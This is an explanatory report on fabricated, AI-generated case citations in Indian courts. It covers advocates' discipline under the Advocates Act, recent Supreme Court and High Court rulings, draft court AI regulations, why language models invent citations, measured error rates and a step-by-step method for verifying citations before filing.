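1. A State Bar Council receives a complaint or takes up a matter itself. It must send the case to a disciplinary committee if it has reason to believe that an advocate on its roll has committed "professional or other misconduct".
2. The committee has three members, two from the council and one advocate from outside it. It fixes a hearing and notifies the advocate and the State's Advocate General, the State government's chief lawyer. Both have a right to be heard.
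3. The committee can summon witnesses and documents as a civil court can. It may then dismiss the complaint, reprimand the advocate, suspend the advocate for as long as it thinks fit, or remove the advocate's name from the roll.
4. Anyone aggrieved by the order, or the Advocate General, has 60 days to appeal to the Bar Council of India. Its disciplinary committee can increase the penalty as well as reduce it.
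5. A further appeal lies to the Supreme Court, again within 60 days.

A referral is therefore only an accusation. A judge's statement that a cited case does not exist would be strong evidence, but the committee would still have to find out who put the case in the filing and what the advocate did to check it.

A suspended advocate cannot practise before any court or authority in India, and an appeal does not automatically pause the penalty. If the state bar council's disciplinary committee does not finish a case within a year, the case moves to the Bar Council of India. The Bombay High Court referred Santosh Damodar Chande to the Maharashtra and Goa council in April 2026, in the matter with no reported link to AI, so the council has until about April 2027. News searches have not found an outcome yet.

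The Act provides no penalty between a reprimand and a suspension. A committee can keep a suspension short, but it cannot fine an advocate or order a course on legal research, which would suit many first mistakes better. A judge's rebuke in court is not a reprimand under the Act, and by itself it has no effect on enrolment. *AI-Hallucinated Citations in Indian Courts*, an article by the law firm Bhatt & Joshi Associates, describes one such rebuke, in which the Punjab and Haryana High Court criticised advocates for consulting AI during a hearing.

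### Which conduct rules apply

The Advocates Act does not define misconduct, but the Bar Council of India's rules on professional conduct fill some of the gap. They require advocates to behave as officers of the court and forbid them to influence a decision by illegal or improper means. Advocates must also try to stop clients from using unfair practices towards the court, and refuse to act for any client who persists. They must not act as a client's mere mouthpiece.

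None of these rules mentions checking citations. The ban on improper means clearly covers an advocate who knows a case is fake. It fits less well where the advocate believed a chatbot, because someone who thinks a case is real is not trying to trick the judge. The general duty of an officer of the court is a better basis for disciplining that advocate, but it is vague.

The Bar Council of India was more specific in June, when members of Parliament asked it about AI. Choudhury's *Can lawyers face action for AI-generated fake citations?* reports that the council said advocates may use AI for preliminary research, summaries, indexing and help with drafting, but must verify every statute, precedent, quotation and legal proposition from authoritative sources. The council also said that using AI is no defence to misconduct.

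That reply is good evidence of how the council would approach a complaint, but it is not a rule. Under section 49 of the Act, a new standard of professional conduct takes effect only once the Chief Justice of India approves it.

### Is carelessness enough?

The July judgment went further than the conduct rules. The Supreme Court of India wrote that an advocate commits misconduct by citing AI-generated judgments "without verification". On a plain reading, carelessness is enough, because the judges did not require the advocate to know that a case was fake or to intend to deceive anyone.

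Older decisions support the opposite view. In *P.D. Khandekar v. Bar Council of Maharashtra* (1984), the Supreme Court held that negligence without moral fault is not professional misconduct. In *D.P. Chadha v. Triyugi Narain Mishra* (2001), it held that an error of judgment is not misconduct and that the underlying intention matters, though misconduct need not involve moral turpitude. In July, Justices Narasimha and Aradhe did not discuss either decision or mention section 35.

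An accused advocate could also argue that the sentence about misconduct was unnecessary to the decision. According to the bank's uncontradicted affidavit, its counsel had cited none of the six faulty authorities, so the judges had no advocate's conduct to assess. The argument is fair as a matter of precedent, but it is unlikely to persuade a disciplinary committee whose decisions can eventually reach the Supreme Court.

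The older cases can be partly reconciled with the July ruling. *Khandekar* and *Chadha* protect advocates who make errors of judgment, such as reading too much into a real decision, but checking whether a decision exists takes only a few minutes and requires no judgment. However, much negligence consists of skipping simple tasks, such as noting a filing deadline, and not every missed deadline is misconduct. There is still good reason to treat unverified citations more severely, because an advocate who cites a case is assuring the judge that it exists, whereas a missed deadline mostly harms the client.

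The judgment of 7 July could help an advocate accused of carelessness, but only slightly. The judges held that an advocate's name could not go on the banks' caution list solely for negligence, since the list was meant for criminality and other serious misconduct. But they were interpreting the purpose of a banking list, not deciding what a Bar Council may punish.

Intent should still affect the penalty. A footnote to the 2 July judgment describes an English case, *Cork v. Smith*, in which a junior at the law firm Pinsent Masons relied on a fabricated statutory quotation generated by the firm's AI program. The supervising partners missed it. When the court asked about the quotation, the firm sent a misleading explanation, also generated by the software. The judge publicly criticised the firm but did not start contempt proceedings, because there was no deliberate dishonesty. The clients moved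 to other lawyers, and the firm reported itself to its regulator.

The Indian judges used the case as an illustration and did not adopt its approach to intent, but it still suggests a sensible way for disciplinary committees to decide on penalties. An advocate who failed to check a citation and admitted it at once would normally deserve a reprimand, while one who knew the cited case was fake, or invented an excuse afterwards, should expect suspension.

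The ruling also leaves open what counts as verification. An advocate who reads the judgment on a court's website has clearly verified it, and asking a second chatbot clearly should not be enough. It is less clear how to treat an advocate who relied on a junior's assurance or on a summary in a paid legal database. The July judgment also makes it misconduct to "cite" an unverified fake, which in a large case could cover the lawyer who drafts the submissions, another who files them and a third who argues from them.

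### What the Bar Councils have done

Justices Narasimha and Aradhe directed the Bar Council of India to form a committee on advocates who submit fake precedents, and to prescribe a guiding principle to prevent this and disciplinary action for any breach.

This was the third time in just over four months that they had approached the council. In February they had asked for its views in *Usha Rani*. In May, at a hearing in the same case, they asked it to set up a committee that included technical experts, Shrivastava reported. Tribune's *Supreme Court asks BCI to form expert panel* (2026) confirms that they wanted a report from the committee.

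The July direction has more force because it is part of a signed judgment, but the judges set no deadline. They also disposed of the appeal, so that case has no later hearing at which they could ask about progress. They could still ask in *Usha Rani*, which was pending when last reported.

News searches up to early December found no sign of the committee or its guidance, though the council may have begun work without announcing it. Its June reply to Parliament already contains much of what an advocate needs to know, so the council could have written a short interim notice quickly.

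On 17 July, the Bar Council of India (2026) sent a circular on social media to every State Bar Council and law school for immediate implementation. SCC Online's *Promotional Reels, Client Testimonials, Legal Influencers* explains that it covers videos filmed in court premises, online advertising for clients, breaches of confidentiality, deepfakes and AI-generated content. The circular is mainly about what advocates and law students post online. Readers could mistake it for the guidance the judges had ordered two weeks earlier, which was to address what advocates file in court.

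When the guidance appears, it cannot add new penalties because Section 35 fixes the list. A fine or compulsory training would need an Act of Parliament. The council could instead explain which existing penalty suits which conduct. Law and Other Things calls for a binding rule on checking citations before filing. The July judgment arguably already created this duty, but a written rule could make discipline more predictable by defining verification and dividing responsibility between the lawyers on a case.

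Any referral by the Bombay High Court would usually go to the Bar Council of Maharashtra and Goa. News searches found only one relevant step by that council, a training event in Mumbai on 21 November organised with an association of law firms. Joshi, in *Never rely blindly on chatbots or submit misleading AI-generated filings*, reported that Justice Prasanna B. Varale of the Supreme Court gave the headline's warning to more than 3,000 advocates, and to 325 bar associations by video. He spoke in Marathi, the State's main language, and also raised the digital divide facing lawyers in small local courts.

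A speech like this reaches far more advocates than a disciplinary case would. But Justice Varale covered many subjects, from constitutional values to patience in building a career, and advocates do not learn how to look up a judgment from a general warning about chatbots.

### The draft court regulations on AI

In July the judges also wrote that regulations on AI were "being deliberated". They almost certainly meant the Supreme Court of India's draft *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026), published on 3 June. According to Supreme Court Observer's *Order in the Digital Court*, Justice Narasimha heads the committee that prepared the draft.

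Regulation 43 of the draft deals directly with fake cases. Any party or lawyer who uses an AI tool to prepare a court document would have to file a declaration with the document. The judge could ask which system the person had used, how much it had contributed and how the person had checked the result. If the document was false or misleading because of AI, the person who submitted it would bear full responsibility and could not blame the software. The court could then make whatever order it thought fit.

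This is stricter than the January judgment, in which Justice Sathaye asked for checking but not disclosure. A declaration would remind people to check, and courts would no longer have to infer AI use from tick marks. But many word processors and legal databases now have AI built in, so honest advocates might have to attach a declaration to almost everything they file, and judges would soon stop reading them. A certificate that someone has opened and read every cited judgment would be more useful, because it directly addresses whether the citations were checked.

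The draft's definition of generative AI could be far more burdensome, because it includes a ban on filing any content made with such tools unless the person discloses its origin and has it verified through a central mechanism. Read literally, this would cover a litigant who used a chatbot to correct the grammar of a letter. A rule this broad does not belong in a definition, and the committee should either narrow it or move it.

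The draft is also looser than the July judgment in one respect. Regulation 8 requires reasonable care to verify AI output used in court, but lets the responsible officer waive verification by giving written reasons. If this exception covered legal research for a judgment, an official could skip the check whose absence led the Supreme Court to set aside the NCLT's decision. The exception makes sense for routine office work, but the final version should explicitly exclude precedents from it.

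The draft regulations give the Bar Councils no role. A judge could presumably still refer an advocate under the Advocates Act, since they leave other laws in force, but they would not require it.

The public originally had until 20 June to comment. The Supreme Court of India's *Extension of time for submission of views/comments* (2026) extended the period, and a notice on the High Court of Uttarakhand's website gives 15 July as the new deadline. LiveLaw's *SCAORA Submits Recommendations On Supreme Court's Draft AI Regulations, Raises Concerns* (2026) reports that the association of lawyers who file cases in the Supreme Court urged caution about using AI in the judicial system.

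The regulations were not in force by late November. Jagran (2026), a Hindi newspaper, still called them a draft on 24 November, and news searches found no official notification. A notification for the Supreme Court would not bring them into force in Mumbai, because each High Court's chief justice would decide when they apply to that court and the courts and tribunals below it. The chief justice could also bring different provisions into force on different dates.

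### An advocate who blamed the clients

Two cases in the autumn tested how judges would assign responsibility after the July ruling. In the first, *Deepak Raheja v. Omkara*, the Supreme Court was hearing appeals against insolvency proceedings involving two hotel companies. Opponents alleged that the appellants had submitted a compilation of fake judgments.

The lawyer who answered for the compilation was an advocate-on-record, qualified to file documents in the Supreme Court. He blamed the clients entirely and claimed not to know what the compilation contained. Thyagarajan reported that the clients' senior counsel then accepted responsibility and asked for forgiveness on their behalf.

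The opponents wanted the judges to refuse to hear the appeals. Justices Dipankar Datta and Augustine George Masih heard them anyway, which was fairer to the clients, who would otherwise have lost because of papers their lawyer had filed. On 15 October the judges dismissed both appeals on the merits and allowed the insolvency proceedings to continue. They made no order for costs, and Thyagarajan did not report any disciplinary referral.

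The advocate's excuse that he did not know what was in the compilation was close to an admission that he had not checked it. The rule against acting as a client's mouthpiece is also meant for situations like this, where a client may hand over research and expect the lawyer to use it. The headline of LiveLaw's *Supreme Court Flags AI-Generated Fake Judgments In Compilation Filed By Party* (2026) attributes the filing to the party, although filing is the advocate-on-record's job.

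Under the Supreme Court Rules, 2013, the judges can themselves remove an advocate-on-record from the court's register for misconduct, temporarily or permanently, and must then inform the Bar Councils. A removed advocate cannot file in the Supreme Court but can still practise elsewhere.

There were reasons for restraint. The judges had not identified which judgments were fake, so a disciplinary committee would have had to start from the beginning. The problem had also come to light in December 2025, well before the July ruling. But the same two judges had then called the error "grave" and "terrible", according to Bar and Bench's *What the India AI Impact Summit means for Indian legal practice*. If an error that serious leads only to criticism in a judgment, advocates will reasonably doubt that zero tolerance applies to them.

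### A State government's fake citation

The second case, *Piyush Mani Tiwari v. State of Madhya Pradesh*, concerned a police officer the State had dismissed in 2024. In its written reply to his petition, the State argued that the High Court could not reassess the evidence against him. It relied heavily on *State of Andhra Pradesh v. S.S. Mohammad Nisar*, which it cited as a Supreme Court judgment at (2008) 5 SCC 230.

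The cited page belongs to a different case, *Sidhartha Vashisht v. State (NCT of Delhi)*, about suspending a sentence during a criminal appeal. Bar and Bench reported that Justice Vivek Kumar Singh concluded the State had "blindly" used AI to draft its reply. The law reports alone proved that the citation was false, whether or not the State had used AI.

The judge cautioned the State and sent copies of his judgment to its Law Secretary and Advocate General. He expected the Advocate General's office to make sure the lawyers drafting the State's documents verify every citation before anyone swears to those documents. Bar and Bench reported no costs order and no referral to a Bar Council.

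Sending the judgment to the Advocate General was practical, since he can introduce a check that applies to every lawyer in his office. It is weaker as discipline, because he has a right to be heard in every misconduct case before the State's disciplinary committee, and his own office was supposed to supervise the faulty work in this case. If the State Bar Council took up the matter, it would be better for an independent lawyer to present it.

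The State also received more lenient treatment than a private litigant might have. Governments are the most frequent litigants in India and have permanent legal departments, so they have less excuse than someone like Yasin for not looking up a page number.

### Why discipline cannot reach a party-in-person

A Bar Council can discipline only the advocates on its roll, because its penalties are reprimanding a member or taking away the right to practise. Parties-in-person have no such right to lose, and neither do the customs and tax officials who relied on fake cases. Those officials answer to their superiors.

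A court can take a similar but more limited step against a director who represents a company. Section 32 of the Advocates Act lets a court permit someone who is not an advocate to appear in a particular case. A judge who finds that a director has filed fake cases could presumably withdraw that permission and tell the company to hire an advocate. But this would affect only that case, and it would be harder to justify against someone who cannot afford a lawyer. In practice, courts mostly have to rely on costs orders, or on contempt proceedings if the deception was deliberate.

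Arguing his own case would not protect an advocate from discipline, because he is still on the roll and section 35 covers "other misconduct" as well as professional misconduct. An advocate who quietly drafted submissions for a party-in-person to sign would also be open to discipline, but the judge would first have to learn that he was involved. That is a good reason to ask a litigant who prepared the document.

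## How AI tools produce cases that do not exist

The Vijayawada trial judge copied four fake cases from an AI tool because she believed they were genuine. They looked genuine because of how a language model, the software behind a chatbot, writes text. Developers train the model on a huge collection of documents to predict which words come next. It then answers a question by adding one short piece of text at a time, each a likely continuation of what comes before.

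Suppose a government lawyer asks for a precedent against reopening the evidence in a police disciplinary case. The model might start with "State of Andhra Pradesh v.", because State governments are parties to many such disputes. It might then add a plausible name, a year in brackets, a volume number, the abbreviation SCC for *Supreme Court Cases*, and a page number. Each part follows the pattern of real citations, but the tool doesn't consult a law report unless it also runs a search. The result can look like *State of Andhra Pradesh v. S.S. Mohammad Nisar*, (2008) 5 SCC 230, which the Madhya Pradesh government cited although that page belongs to a different case.

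The same thing happens outside law. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different, believable title, and all three were wrong.

Kalai and colleagues argue that language models make errors when facts follow no pattern. A model can learn the format of an Indian citation from any large set of judgments, but no rule connects the names of the parties to a page number such as 230. The model can get that link right only if the training text contained it, preferably many times. Many people instead treat next-word prediction as the whole explanation, including Aggarwal, Desikan and Patel in *Non-existent citations, real consequences*, a commentary on the Supreme Court's July ruling. Kalai and colleagues disagree because people also produce one word at a time.

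They also proved a lower limit on such errors. After the first stage of training, a model's error rate on patternless facts should be at least about the share of those facts that appeared only once in the training text. If a fifth of birthdays appeared only once in that text, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The proof assumes that the model's confidence roughly matches how often it is right, which is usually true at that stage.

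Case law probably fits this description. Thousands of later judgments cite a famous constitutional decision, while a routine High Court ruling on a rent licence may appear in the training text once or not at all. Hemrajani (2025), in *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India*, suggests that the problem is worse for Indian law than for most because models learn mainly from Western legal texts. That is plausible, but Hemrajani did not test it.

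### Why models guess

A chatbot could avoid inventing a case by answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, argue that developers discourage that answer through the tests they use to compare and improve models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

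They propose stating a confidence threshold in the instructions and penalising wrong answers to match. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer would lose nine points, so the same guess with a 10% chance of being right would lose eight points on average. They note that India's JEE, NEET and GATE entrance exams already penalise wrong answers. Legal research also needs a high threshold, because a lawyer can keep looking after getting no answer but may face a disciplinary committee for filing a fake case.

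The argument explains the incentive well, but it does not show how many hallucinations would disappear if developers changed the scoring. It weakens the claim by Aggarwal and colleagues that no future version of the technology will eliminate the problem. A program that answered only from a fixed database and otherwise declined would never invent a case, but it would decline most questions. Developers therefore have to decide how often a useful tool should refuse to answer.

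### What changes when the tool searches first

Many legal research products search a database and give the model the text they find before it writes, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. This helps because the model can copy a case's name and number from a real document. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of 33 models on Thai legislation, found that when models had a search tool, the rate of invented citations depended on whether they used it. The 13 proprietary models had rates at or near zero. Some small models that rarely or never searched invented about a fifth of the sections they cited.

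A search can also find the wrong case, such as one with similar facts decided under a different statute. Even when the search finds the right case, the model may misread it, for instance by presenting the losing side's argument as the court's ruling. It may also put quotation marks around a sentence that sounds like the judge but appears nowhere in the judgment. If the search finds nothing, the model may still make up a case based on its training.

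Court records suggest that products sold to lawyers have not eliminated these failures. In Charlotin's worldwide database of court decisions, two American entries from April 2026 name LexisNexis products as the tool. One involved seven fabricated cases and the other three. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted roughly 30 to 40 American entries that involved lawyers and named a specialist legal product.

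These entries are weaker evidence against the products than they appear. A lawyer may have used several tools, and naming a respected one is less embarrassing than admitting to using a free chatbot. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, an appeal Vaquill describes, the lawyer listed two legal research services among her sources, and the court did not determine which source had produced the errors.

Designers can also make a tool withhold an answer it cannot support, since a blank answer is much safer for a lawyer than a fake case. *Falkor-IRAC* (2026) describes an Indian prototype that checks citations against a collection of 51 cases. It finished only three of ten test questions and gave no citation for two of those three. The trial was far too small to show that the tool works in practice.

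### Three types of false citation

False citations fall into three types, which call for different checks:

- **No such case.** No court gave the judgment. *Chidambaram Pillai v. SAL Ramasamy*, from the Vijayawada order, is an example.
- **A real case under the wrong name or number.** The name and the reference do not belong together. An American example gave the reference 995 F.2d 348 for *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, but it belongs to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*
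- **A real case with an invented passage.** The judgment exists, but the words or paragraph credited to it do not. Law and Other Things reports that the Delhi High Court dealt with a citation like this in September 2025.

Aggarwal and colleagues found that, of the six authorities in the NCLT's Essel order, three did not exist, two were real cases cited correctly but with invented paragraphs, and one was a real case with both a wrong reference and an invented paragraph. *Jyoti*, the case nobody could trace in the Bombay eviction dispute, most likely did not exist, like the first three.

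People made mistakes in citations long before chatbots. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, ran an AI checker on American appeal briefs filed before 2022 and found more than ten citation errors made by people.

None of the three types covers a lawyer or chatbot that cites a real case and quotes it accurately but draws the wrong conclusion. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues for a broader test, under which a citation also fails if the source does not support the claim. That standard is sensible for choosing a research tool but too strict for punishing advocates.

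### How often current tools make these errors

*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which hallucination rates on questions about American federal cases ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. Those models are long out of date, and the study tested answers to questions about cases, not only citations.

In a recent test of case citations, Liu and colleagues gave eight generations of ChatGPT the same 92 requests for legal documents, modelled on filings that had got people into trouble. They checked more than 8,000 citations against two American databases. They counted a citation as false if the case did not exist or its name did not match its reference, which covers the first two types of error.

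The share of false citations fell from around 25% for GPT-3.5 to 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. At the GPT-5.1 rate, a document with ten citations would have about an even chance of containing at least one false one if errors were spread at random. The true chance is probably lower, since errors tend to cluster in documents on obscure points.

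Newer models cite more cases per document, and less famous ones, which is part of the problem. The GPT-3.5 models mostly cited landmark cases, with a median of over 500 later citations, while the median for GPT-4o was as low as 105. A lawyer may prefer the more specific cases, but they are harder to check. The error count also leaves out invented passages and misreadings, so the full error rate would be higher.

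*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) relies on this test to say that the problem is not fading with newer models. But the newest model tested was a year old by late 2026, so the test cannot show whether this is true of the models available then. On Thai legislation, *NitiBench+* found that the best models almost never invented a section, even when they worked from memory. The weaker models varied widely. One weaker model with extra legal training, GLM 5.3 Flash X Legal, invented 11.1% of its citations, compared with 14.9% for the general model it came from.

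AI models may cite legislation more reliably than case law. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), 66.9% of the precedents that models mentioned were hallucinations, compared with 14.8% of the laws. The models included o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, so the absolute figures are dated. But the gap makes sense, because a country has far fewer statutes than judgments, and lawyers write about the statutes much more often.

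AI tools can also cite real laws that do not support the claim much more often than they invent laws. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) examined 5,140 numbered citations from 15 models. Only 1.6% pointed to a law that did not exist, but 45.2% pointed to a real one that did not support the claim. A person who checked only whether each law existed would have missed nearly all the errors. The best performer, GPT-5.4, was right 90.3% of the time.

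In an evaluation published in 2025, legal research products hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. *Commit or Abstain?* quotes this range, which is the figure usually given for such products. It covers both incorrect answers and answers whose sources do not support them. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) describes it as the share of responses with false citations, which overstates how often the products invented cases. Searches found no comparable test of the versions on sale in late 2026.

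The same paper gives another reason to distrust any single percentage. When its researchers checked identical text against two versions of one national legal registry, compiled ten weeks apart, the measured hallucination rate fell from 15–21% to 0.1–1.1% and the ranking of the four systems changed. Real citations look fake if they are missing from the database, so a test of Indian law would need very good coverage of High Court and tribunal decisions.

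Hemrajani asked five models that ranked highly in April 2024, and a junior lawyer, for at least five Indian cases about a customer who found insects in a restaurant drink. One of the models, Gemini, could search the internet. A manual check found that every case the models supplied was either invented or irrelevant. The test covered only one legal problem, and its results do not separate invented cases from irrelevant ones. No similar test of current models seems to exist.

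A newer Indian test measured how often chatbots give wrong verdicts with high confidence. In early 2026, John, Singh and Panachakel, in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, gave three consumer chatbots 60 scenarios, mostly on contract law, and asked for a verdict with a confidence score out of ten. Meta AI, used through WhatsApp, was wrong with a score of nine or ten in 31.7% of the scenarios. The figures were 15.0% for Perplexity, which searches the web, and 6.7% for ChatGPT running GPT-5.2.

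These are wrong answers, not fake cases, and telling each chatbot to rule like a Supreme Court judge may have inflated the confidence scores. Still, they show why even confident answers need checking and that the choice of chatbot matters, particularly for people without lawyers, who are more likely to use a free one built into a messaging app.

### What the Charlotin database counts

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, along with some in which AI use was only alleged. The total was 1,455 on 17 May 2026. Vaquill reported that it had reached 2,184 by 10 October, an average increase of about five a day.

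The United States accounted for 1,492 of the October total, or 68%. The other 692 cover every other country in the database, including India, for which searches found no separate published figure. Aggarwal and colleagues cite a July MediaNama article that lists ten Indian cases, but ten is a minimum and does not come from Charlotin's count.

The database includes the NCLT's Essel order and records a judge as the AI user. That entry, from a version of the database that predates the July ruling, lists six cases as fabricated, but only three of them did not exist at all. Anyone using the database to compare the three types of error would therefore need to read the decisions.

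Nobody can calculate an error rate from the total without knowing how many filings people prepared with AI in all. The 2,184 bad filings would be about 0.2% of a million, or about 2.2% of 100,000. The total also leaves out fake cases that nobody noticed, and the NCLT's six fake cases went unchallenged through an entire appeal.

Vaquill counted 885 American entries for people without lawyers and 587 involving lawyers, but nobody knows how many filings each group prepared with AI, so these counts don't show that people without lawyers make more mistakes per filing. Comparisons between countries also depend on who reports the decisions, and several American contributors regularly send cases to Charlotin. India could have a low total even if its filings contain many fake cases, because most litigation there ends in district courts, whose orders probably get much less attention from journalists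 and researchers.

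## How to check a citation before filing it

In *Pooja Ramesh Singh*, the July insolvency case, the Supreme Court judges exposed six faulty authorities by looking each one up. Anyone can do the same before filing a document, in five steps:

1. Find the full judgment in an official or established database, searching by the parties' names and by the citation number.
2. Compare the names, court, date and number with the first page of the judgment.
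3. Read the quoted paragraph in the original, along with the paragraphs around it.
4. Decide whether the judgment supports the point, and check that no later decision or statute has displaced it.
5. Save a copy from the database and give it to the court.

The search has to end at the judgment itself. LiveLaw's *Lawyer Has Duty To Cross-Verify* reports that at a Supreme Court hearing in February, an advocate said he had taken the fake judgments in his petition from articles on websites. Justice Nagarathna told him to "go to the real judgement and verify". Advocates who don't use chatbots therefore need this check too.

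Comparing dates can expose a citation that a chatbot has combined from several cases. The Free Press Journal's *AI-Fabricated Case Laws Alarm Legal Fraternity As Courts Flag Rising Risks* quotes a lawyer from Borivali, Mumbai, who used AI to prepare a tax appeal. The tool dated a 2018 decision to 2015, the year of an older case it discussed. The tool also mixed up names and legal principles, and the authorities found that every case in the appeal was fictitious.

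For the third step, it helps to search the judgment for a distinctive phrase from the quotation. Paragraph numbers can differ between publishers, so a passage cited to paragraph 44 may be in paragraph 46. If the quotation isn't anywhere in the judgment, the filer should delete it or quote what the judge wrote.

The fourth step takes the most skill. A real, accurately quoted judgment is no use if a higher court has reversed it. The number of judges matters too, because a smaller bench of the Supreme Court must follow a larger one. Later changes are easy to miss. For example, many copies of the January Bombay order still print paragraph 22 without mentioning that the Supreme Court expunged remarks from it.

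The copy in the fifth step must come from the database, not the chatbot. In *Deepak Raheja*, opponents alleged that a whole compilation of judgments was fake, so a printed text alone proves little. Some courts make copies easy to authenticate. An order of 12 August from the Delhi High Court (2026) carries a note that readers can scan it to verify it on the court's portal.

A chatbot can suggest search terms or a line of cases that a lawyer would not have thought of, and lawyers have to read a judgment before relying on it, however they found it. So the lawyer who told The Free Press Journal that all this checking makes AI "almost redundant" for legal research goes too far. But any estimate of the time AI saves should account for the time these steps take.

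### Where to look, and what it costs

The best starting point for Supreme Court judgments is e-SCR, the electronic version of the official *Supreme Court Reports*. Anyone can use it free through the eCourts judgments portal, the Supreme Court's website or its mobile app, according to the High Court of Gujarat's circular *Launch of electronic version of Supreme Court of Report (e-SCR)* (2023). It held about 34,000 judgments at its launch in January 2023, according to The Logical Indian's *SC E-committee To Organise Virtual Demo Of ESCR Free Judgement Search Portal*, and the Chief Justice promised to put new ones online within 24 hours.

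| Source | What it covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| e-SCR | Supreme Court judgments in the official reports | Free |
| eCourts judgments portal | e-SCR and High Court judgments | Free |
| High Court websites | Each court's own judgments and orders | Free |
| Websites of the NCLT, the NCLAT and the insolvency regulator | Insolvency orders | Free |
| Indian Kanoon | Judgments of the Supreme Court, High Courts and many tribunals | Free to read, with a paid premium tier |
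| SCC Online and Manupatra | Judgments of many courts and tribunals, with editorial notes | Subscription |

Searches found no public price list for SCC Online or Manupatra. They help most at the fourth step, because their editors track how later courts have treated a decision. Indian Kanoon is a rougher substitute. Its page for *Shemaroo Entertainment Ltd vs Super Cassettes Industries Private* (Jamdar, 2023), a Bombay High Court order, gives the judge, the date, the text and the number of judgments that cite it. The number doesn't show whether the later courts agreed, so the user still has to open those judgments.

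The e-SCR search engine accepts free text, a case type and year, a judge's name, a year and volume, or the number of judges, according to Outlook India's *CJI announces launch of electronic Supreme Court Reports (e-SCR) project*. The list does not include page numbers in a private series such as *Supreme Court Cases*, so someone who has only a reference like (2018) 16 SCC 228 can search for the parties' names instead.

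Neutral citations avoid this problem because they do not depend on a publisher. The July judgment's number, 2026 INSC 668, consists of the year, a code for the Supreme Court of India and a running number. The January order's number, 2026:BHC-AS:828, identifies the Bombay High Court and its appellate side. The Logical Indian reported in 2023 that the Supreme Court was adopting the system after the High Courts of Delhi and Kerala.

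A chatbot can invent a neutral citation as easily as a page number. Because courts number their judgments in sequence, an invented number will often lead to a real judgment with different parties, so a person who checks only that the link opens will miss the mistake.

### The six citations in the insolvency case

The NCLT relied on six authorities to hold that a guarantee was still in force. The Supreme Court of India explained what was wrong with each in paragraph 15 of its judgment. The last column shows the earliest step that would have exposed each problem.

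| Authority as the NCLT cited it | What the judges found | Earliest step that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| *State Bank of India v. Shree Ram Urban Infrastructure*, 2020 SCC OnLine SC 341 | The number belongs to *M. Subramaniam v. S. Janaki*, and the quoted paragraph does not exist | Comparing names with numbers |
| *Everest Kento Cylinders v. Union of India*, (2015) 2 SCC 1 | Correct citation, non-existent paragraph | Reading the paragraph |
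| *ICICI Bank v. Urban Infrastructure Real Estate*, (2019) 16 SCC 528 | Non-existent citation | Searching |
| *V.S. Dempo & Co. v. Reliance Communications*, (2021) 10 SCC 176 | Non-existent citation | Searching |
| *Canara Bank v. N.G. Subbaraya Setty*, (2018) 16 SCC 228 | Correct citation, non-existent paragraph | Reading the paragraph |
| *Sarbjit Singh v. Union Bank of India*, (2022) 7 SCC 464 | Non-existent citation | Searching |

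Searching for each authority to see whether it exists exposes three of the six, and comparing names with numbers exposes a fourth. *Everest Kento* and *Canara Bank* pass both tests. A lawyer who spot-checked one authority, and only for existence, would have had an even chance of finding nothing wrong.

The State Bank citation also shows why it helps to search by both name and number. A subscriber who typed in the number would have opened a real judgment and might have stopped there. A search for the names would probably have found no match.

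Trying to read all six quoted passages would have exposed every fault, because a case that does not exist has no passage to read. If time is short, going straight to the quoted paragraph is the most efficient check. Finding a genuine passage does not, however, establish that it supports the argument.

*Jyoti w/o Dinesh Tulsiani v. Elegant Associates*, the case cited in the Bombay eviction dispute, fails at the first step because Justice Sathaye and his clerks could not find it. Databases may leave out "w/o" ("wife of"), so a careful searcher would look for "Tulsiani" and "Elegant Associates" separately and try other spellings.

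Even if *Jyoti* is a real decision missing from the databases, a lawyer can't tell the judge what the court decided without the text, so the case should stay out of the submissions until someone finds a copy.

### Who should do the checking

The person who files a document should check its citations first, because that person chose the authorities and has to read them anyway to use them properly. Otherwise, the opponent and the judge would each have to do the same search. In July, the Supreme Court of India asked readers to "imagine the hardship" if courts had to authenticate every judgment an advocate cited.

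Opponents are a good second check because they gain from exposing a fake citation. But some cases have no opponent in court, and some opponents cannot afford a lawyer. An opponent can also miss a fake citation, as seems to have happened during the NCLAT appeal.

The court registry, which receives documents, does not currently check citations. Law and Other Things describes a clerk stamping a written submission and placing it in the file without anyone confirming that the cases exist. Clerks could run a simple search for the cases, but they should not have to decide whether a judgment supports an argument.

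Judges should at least read every authority their decision will rely on, wherever it came from. This matters most when they do their own research, as the Vijayawada trial judge did, because checking lawyers' filings would not catch mistakes in that research.

How much more judges could do depends on their workload. Law and Other Things cites a median of 4,270 cases per judge a year, which comes from *Decision time*, a *Data & Policy* study of more than 1,700 courts. *Decision time* is mainly about speed, measured by the median number of days a court takes to decide a case. It found that the workload per judge was lower in the slow courts than in the fast ones, so a large caseload is a poor guide to which courts are struggling.

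The India Justice Report puts the national average at 2,200 cases per district judge, according to ThePrint's *Only 15 judges per million population in the country* (2025). That is about half the other count. The two sources likely counted cases or judges differently. Comparing a median with an average probably does not explain the gap, because a few overloaded judges would push the average up.

Even at the lower figure, district judges could not look up every citation. A judge with 2,200 cases and 250 working days a year would hear about nine cases a day if each came up only once a year, and many come up more often. If each case contained ten citations and each citation took three minutes to look up, checking them would take four and a half hours a day.

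### A signed certificate

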